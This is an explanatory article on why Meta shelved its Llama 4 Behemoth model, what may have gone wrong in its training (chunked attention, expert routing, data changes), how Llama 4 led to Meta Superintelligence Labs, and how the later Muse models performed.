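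Neither The Decoder nor Slashdot reports a reply from Meta. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, writes that the company "later admitted" using unreleased versions tuned for specific tasks to raise its scores in those areas. He does not say when or where Meta made this admission, and Zuckerberg's known admission is only about LMArena. In July 2026 Fortune still quoted Al-Dahle's original denial, attributing it to "a former Meta AI executive".

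## What happened to Behemoth, and how did Llama 4 lead to the June 2025 reboot?

Meta has never released Behemoth, the largest of the three Llama 4 models and the only one outsiders could not test. It fell further behind schedule while Mark Zuckerberg was looking for new leaders for Meta's AI work. He has since said publicly that he was unhappy with Llama 4's direction.

### Three target dates and no release

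Meta never promised the public a release date for Behemoth. Internally, it first aimed for April 2025, to coincide with its first AI conference for developers. It then moved the target to June, and by mid-May to "fall or later". These dates come from Dow Jones' *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025), a copy of a 15 May Wall Street Journal story that cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly, and that staff doubted it was enough of an advance to justify a release.

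Some engineers and researchers also worried that Behemoth would not match Meta's public claims about it. The scores Meta announced in April could still be accurate, since a model can do well on a few chosen tests and disappoint in general use. A Meta spokesman declined to comment.

Delays were common at the time. OpenAI had expected to release GPT-5 in mid-2024 but still had not done so, and Anthropic had announced Claude 3.5 Opus but never released it. But at Meta, according to the Journal's sources, senior executives blamed the team that built Llama 4 for the lack of progress and were considering significant management changes.

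In July the New York Times, as quoted by Siegler, reported that Wang and a few other leaders of Meta's new lab had discussed dropping Behemoth and developing a closed model instead. The report cited two unnamed people. BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, a copy of a TechCrunch story, adds that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of weak internal results, and that testing reportedly stopped when the new lab opened. A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company's position on open source was "unchanged" and that it had never released everything it developed, which left Meta free to shelve Behemoth.

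By April 2026 Meta had not released Behemoth or given a timeline for its release, according to the blog of the software company Codersera. Meta's new flagship models belong to a different family, called Muse. Meta has in practice abandoned Behemoth, but the explanations still come from unnamed sources and outside analysts.

### What may have gone wrong in training

*Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the most detailed technical explanation. It blames several design choices, starting with how Behemoth handled long texts.

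In a language model, a mechanism called attention relates each token to the tokens before it. A text of n tokens contains about n²/2 pairs of tokens to compare, so doubling the text quadruples the work. Behemoth used "chunked" attention, which splits the text into blocks of c tokens and compares each token only with earlier tokens in its own block. That leaves about nc/2 pairs. With 32,000 tokens in blocks of 8,000, the number falls from 512 million to 128 million.

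The drawback is that the first token in a block has no access to the text before it. Some of Behemoth's layers still covered the whole text, but Patel and colleagues think this was not enough for the model to follow a chain of reasoning longer than one block. They also believe Meta lacked the long-text tests that would have exposed the problem.

Another possible cause is the way Behemoth matched tokens with experts. In most mixture-of-experts models, a router picks experts for each token, which can overload some experts and leave others with little training. Behemoth started with the reverse method, in which the router picks the same number of tokens for each expert. If a batch has T tokens, the model has E experts, and each token goes to K experts on average, every expert gets K × T / E tokens. With 128,000 tokens, 16 experts and K = 1, that is 8,000 each.

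But this method can send some tokens to several experts and others to few or none. It also works badly when people use the model, because the model generates one token at a time, which leaves the router very few tokens to choose from. Meta switched to the usual method partway through training. Patel and colleagues believe the switch left Behemoth meaningfully worse than if Meta had used the usual method from the start.

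They say Meta also changed its data during training, from public collections of web pages to pages collected by its own web crawler, and then struggled to clean the new data and remove duplicates. Researchers were pursuing competing ideas, and no leader chose between them. Some design changes went into the model without proper ablations, which are experiments that compare a model with and without a change.

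All this fits the "training challenges" the Journal reported. But Patel and colleagues present much of it as their own belief and name no insiders, and Meta has published no technical paper on Llama 4 that others could use to check their account.

### From a phone call to a new lab

Zuckerberg began asking people for advice in April 2025, shortly after the launch. One of them was Wang, then the 28-year-old chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, recounts what the two men said about their exchange on a podcast in October 2026. Zuckerberg messaged Wang to ask for a call, which by his recollection lasted about 44 minutes. Two days later, Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position.

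Wang's main advice was that a few very good people matter more than a large staff. Zuckerberg recalled on the podcast that he was unhappy with Llama 4's direction and willing to start again with a new team. This is the clearest evidence that Llama 4 set off the reboot, because it comes from the person who made the decision. But he was promoting a new model at the time, and a story in which failure led to success suited him. Fortune gave the date some independent support when it reported in June 2025 that Zuckerberg and Wang had begun spending more time together that April.

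Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that Zuckerberg planned to hire about 50 people for a "superintelligence" group. The story, summarised in The Decoder's *Zuckerberg forms elite AI team to catch up with competitors*, described the group as a direct response to his dissatisfaction with Llama 4 and reported that people inside Meta thought the model had been oversold and performed poorly. Zuckerberg was interviewing most candidates himself, some at his homes, and had rearranged the office so the new team could sit near him.

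Much of this later proved right. Zuckerberg has confirmed that he was dissatisfied. Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab* describes a September 2025 visit to Meta, when Wang and a couple of dozen researchers were working next to Zuckerberg's desk. The reports of a 50-person target and of internal criticism of Llama 4 still come only from unnamed sources.

Later in June Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, and Wang joined as Meta's first chief AI officer. On 30 June Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in a memo to staff, which Goldman obtained (*Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, 2025). "Superintelligence" has no agreed definition but usually means AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. Nat Friedman, a former head of the coding site GitHub, would lead the lab's work on products and applied research.

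Zuckerberg wrote that MSL would include "all of our foundations, product, and FAIR teams" as well as a new lab for the next generation of models. Since he listed foundations and product separately, he had probably already split the GenAI group that built Llama 4. The group's staff now worked under Wang, but Zuckerberg gave the new lab the job of building Llama 4's successor.

### What the insiders blame

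Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, traces the trouble back to Llama 3. In *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he says that an AI lab normally has some people improving the current model and others exploring entirely new approaches. By his account, Meta put everything it had into Llama 3 and so "unwittingly killed the pipeline". When it began building Llama 4, it had no such exploratory work to draw on and was behind on reasoning and mixture of experts.

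This claim is convincing on reasoning models. OpenAI released its first in September 2024, while Meta's first came out in April 2026. Meta was developing some reasoning models in January 2025 but released none of them with Scout and Maverick. The claim is weaker on mixture of experts, because Meta deliberately chose not to use that design for Llama 3 for technical reasons, though the choice may have left the company without useful experience.

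Zuckerberg places more emphasis on how he organised the work. In September 2025 he told Sources only that Meta had not been on course to reach the frontier, and that the best team for such work was "the smallest group of people who can fit the whole thing in their heads". A year later he accepted more of the blame, saying he had wrongly assumed that scaling up language models would resemble Meta's other machine-learning work, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*.

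Zuckerberg explained the mistake in another interview that month. 龙's *扎克伯格谈Muse* gives his answers in Chinese translation. He said he had built the team as he would for Instagram's recommendations or for advertising, with hundreds or even thousands of people working in parallel, but that a language model needs a small group that works closely together. He called the period after Llama 4 the scariest moment and said he had believed Meta was on track.

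That last claim is a little surprising, since the reported delays before the launch, partly over weak test results, should have been a warning. Zuckerberg may have thought the extra time had fixed the problem, or he may not have heard all the bad news.

Bosworth's and Zuckerberg's explanations can both be true, since a big team working on one release could occupy the people who would otherwise explore new ideas. Patel and colleagues' description of competing projects without a clear leader also fits Zuckerberg's account. But the two explanations call for different remedies. Zuckerberg's implies that Meta needed a smaller team, while Bosworth's implies that it needed to protect some researchers from the demands of the next release, whatever the team's size.

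Yann LeCun agrees that Meta neglected new ideas, but he says his researchers had plenty and the product teams didn't use them. Windows Central reports that he also blamed Zuckerberg for pushing the teams to develop AI too fast. Zuckerberg's later approach suggests he saw some risk in rushing. He told Sources that he no longer gave his AI researchers deadlines, because deadlines would make them settle for less than "the full thing".

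LeCun gives a different reason for the reboot. He told the Financial Times that the benchmark results were "fudged", and that Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved in this" and sidelined the whole GenAI group, The Decoder reports. The new lab's takeover of the next model supports the claim about sidelining. But "this" seems to refer to the benchmark results, and Zuckerberg's own explanations are all about Llama 4's quality and how he organised the team.

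In his late April interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Zuckerberg also spoke calmly about the tuned Maverick and treated it as a poor guide to what users wanted. He might have been angrier in private. Still, LeCun is the only named insider who links the reboot to the benchmark affair, and he wasn't part of the Llama 4 team. The people who spoke to the Journal in May said executives were frustrated with the team's performance.

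### Would Meta have rebuilt its AI work anyway?

Zuckerberg turned to Wang only in April 2025, after people had tried Llama 4. Meta had other reasons to worry, and Patel and colleagues argue that "the real wake-up call" was losing the lead in open-weight models to DeepSeek. But DeepSeek was already famous by January, and Zuckerberg still left the GenAI group in charge.

DeepSeek and the new reasoning models mattered more as the standard that Llama 4 failed to meet. Maverick was clearly better than any Llama 3 model and would probably have looked like a success if rivals had not improved. But it trailed DeepSeek's latest V3 model on Artificial Analysis's index, and Meta had no reasoning model to offer. Fortune (2025) called the new lab "a bold bid for relevance" against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Brown, in *A Poachable AI Godfather?*, likewise saw Wang's hiring as a sign of Zuckerberg's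 impatience with Meta's efforts to keep up. Zuckerberg acted when he did because Llama 4 was mediocre, which was such a serious problem because of the competition.

Behemoth's failure probably added to the pressure. The call to Wang came before the Journal reported the delay to "fall or later", so the delay may not have prompted the call. But if Behemoth had come out in June and performed as advertised, the GenAI group would have had a much better case for building the next model.

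Parts of Meta's plan predated Llama 4. Zuckerberg wrote in the June memo that he had worked with Wang for several years and that Friedman had advised Meta for the past year. Meta had also broken ground on a huge data centre in Louisiana at the end of 2024. In January 2025 it planned to spend $60 billion to $65 billion that year, and it eventually spent $72.2 billion. Because Meta had planned most of its spending on computing before the launch, Llama 4 explains the change of leaders and the new lab much better than it explains that spending.

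### What the new lab has produced

MSL released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, a year and three days after Scout and Maverick. It was a closed model that nobody could download, but people could use it in Meta's AI app and on its website, and selected partners could build on it.

Muse Spark was far better than Llama 4. By Meta's own measurements, it scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 69.8% for Maverick. Kahn reports that rivals still scored higher, with 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 92.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 92.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *Life After Llama* reports that Muse Spark led on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult medical questions, with 42.8% against 40.1% for GPT-5.4. Meta admitted that Muse Spark lagged in coding and in long tasks that a model carries out by itself.

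Meta said it had rebuilt its training methods over nine months and could now match Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. The results don't show which insider was right, because Zuckerberg had changed the staff, management and methods together. In March 2026 Meta also supplemented its small team by setting up a separate engineering organisation to supply the models with data. Fortune reports that some of the organisation's engineers found the work mind-numbing.

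Meta soon moved partway back towards open weights. In August it released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Meta's developers also still used models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI alongside Meta's own, Bosworth told Kantrowitz in July.

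Muse Wonder followed on 12 October 2026. According to Witman, it was the first of the lab's models that Meta called frontier-class, and *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) uses the same word. Meta also announced a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, but VentureBeat reports that it let outside developers build only on the weaker one. In April, Kahn had cautioned that independent testers still needed to confirm Muse Spark's scores, given what Meta had done with Llama 4's. The same caution applies to Meta's description of Muse Wonder.
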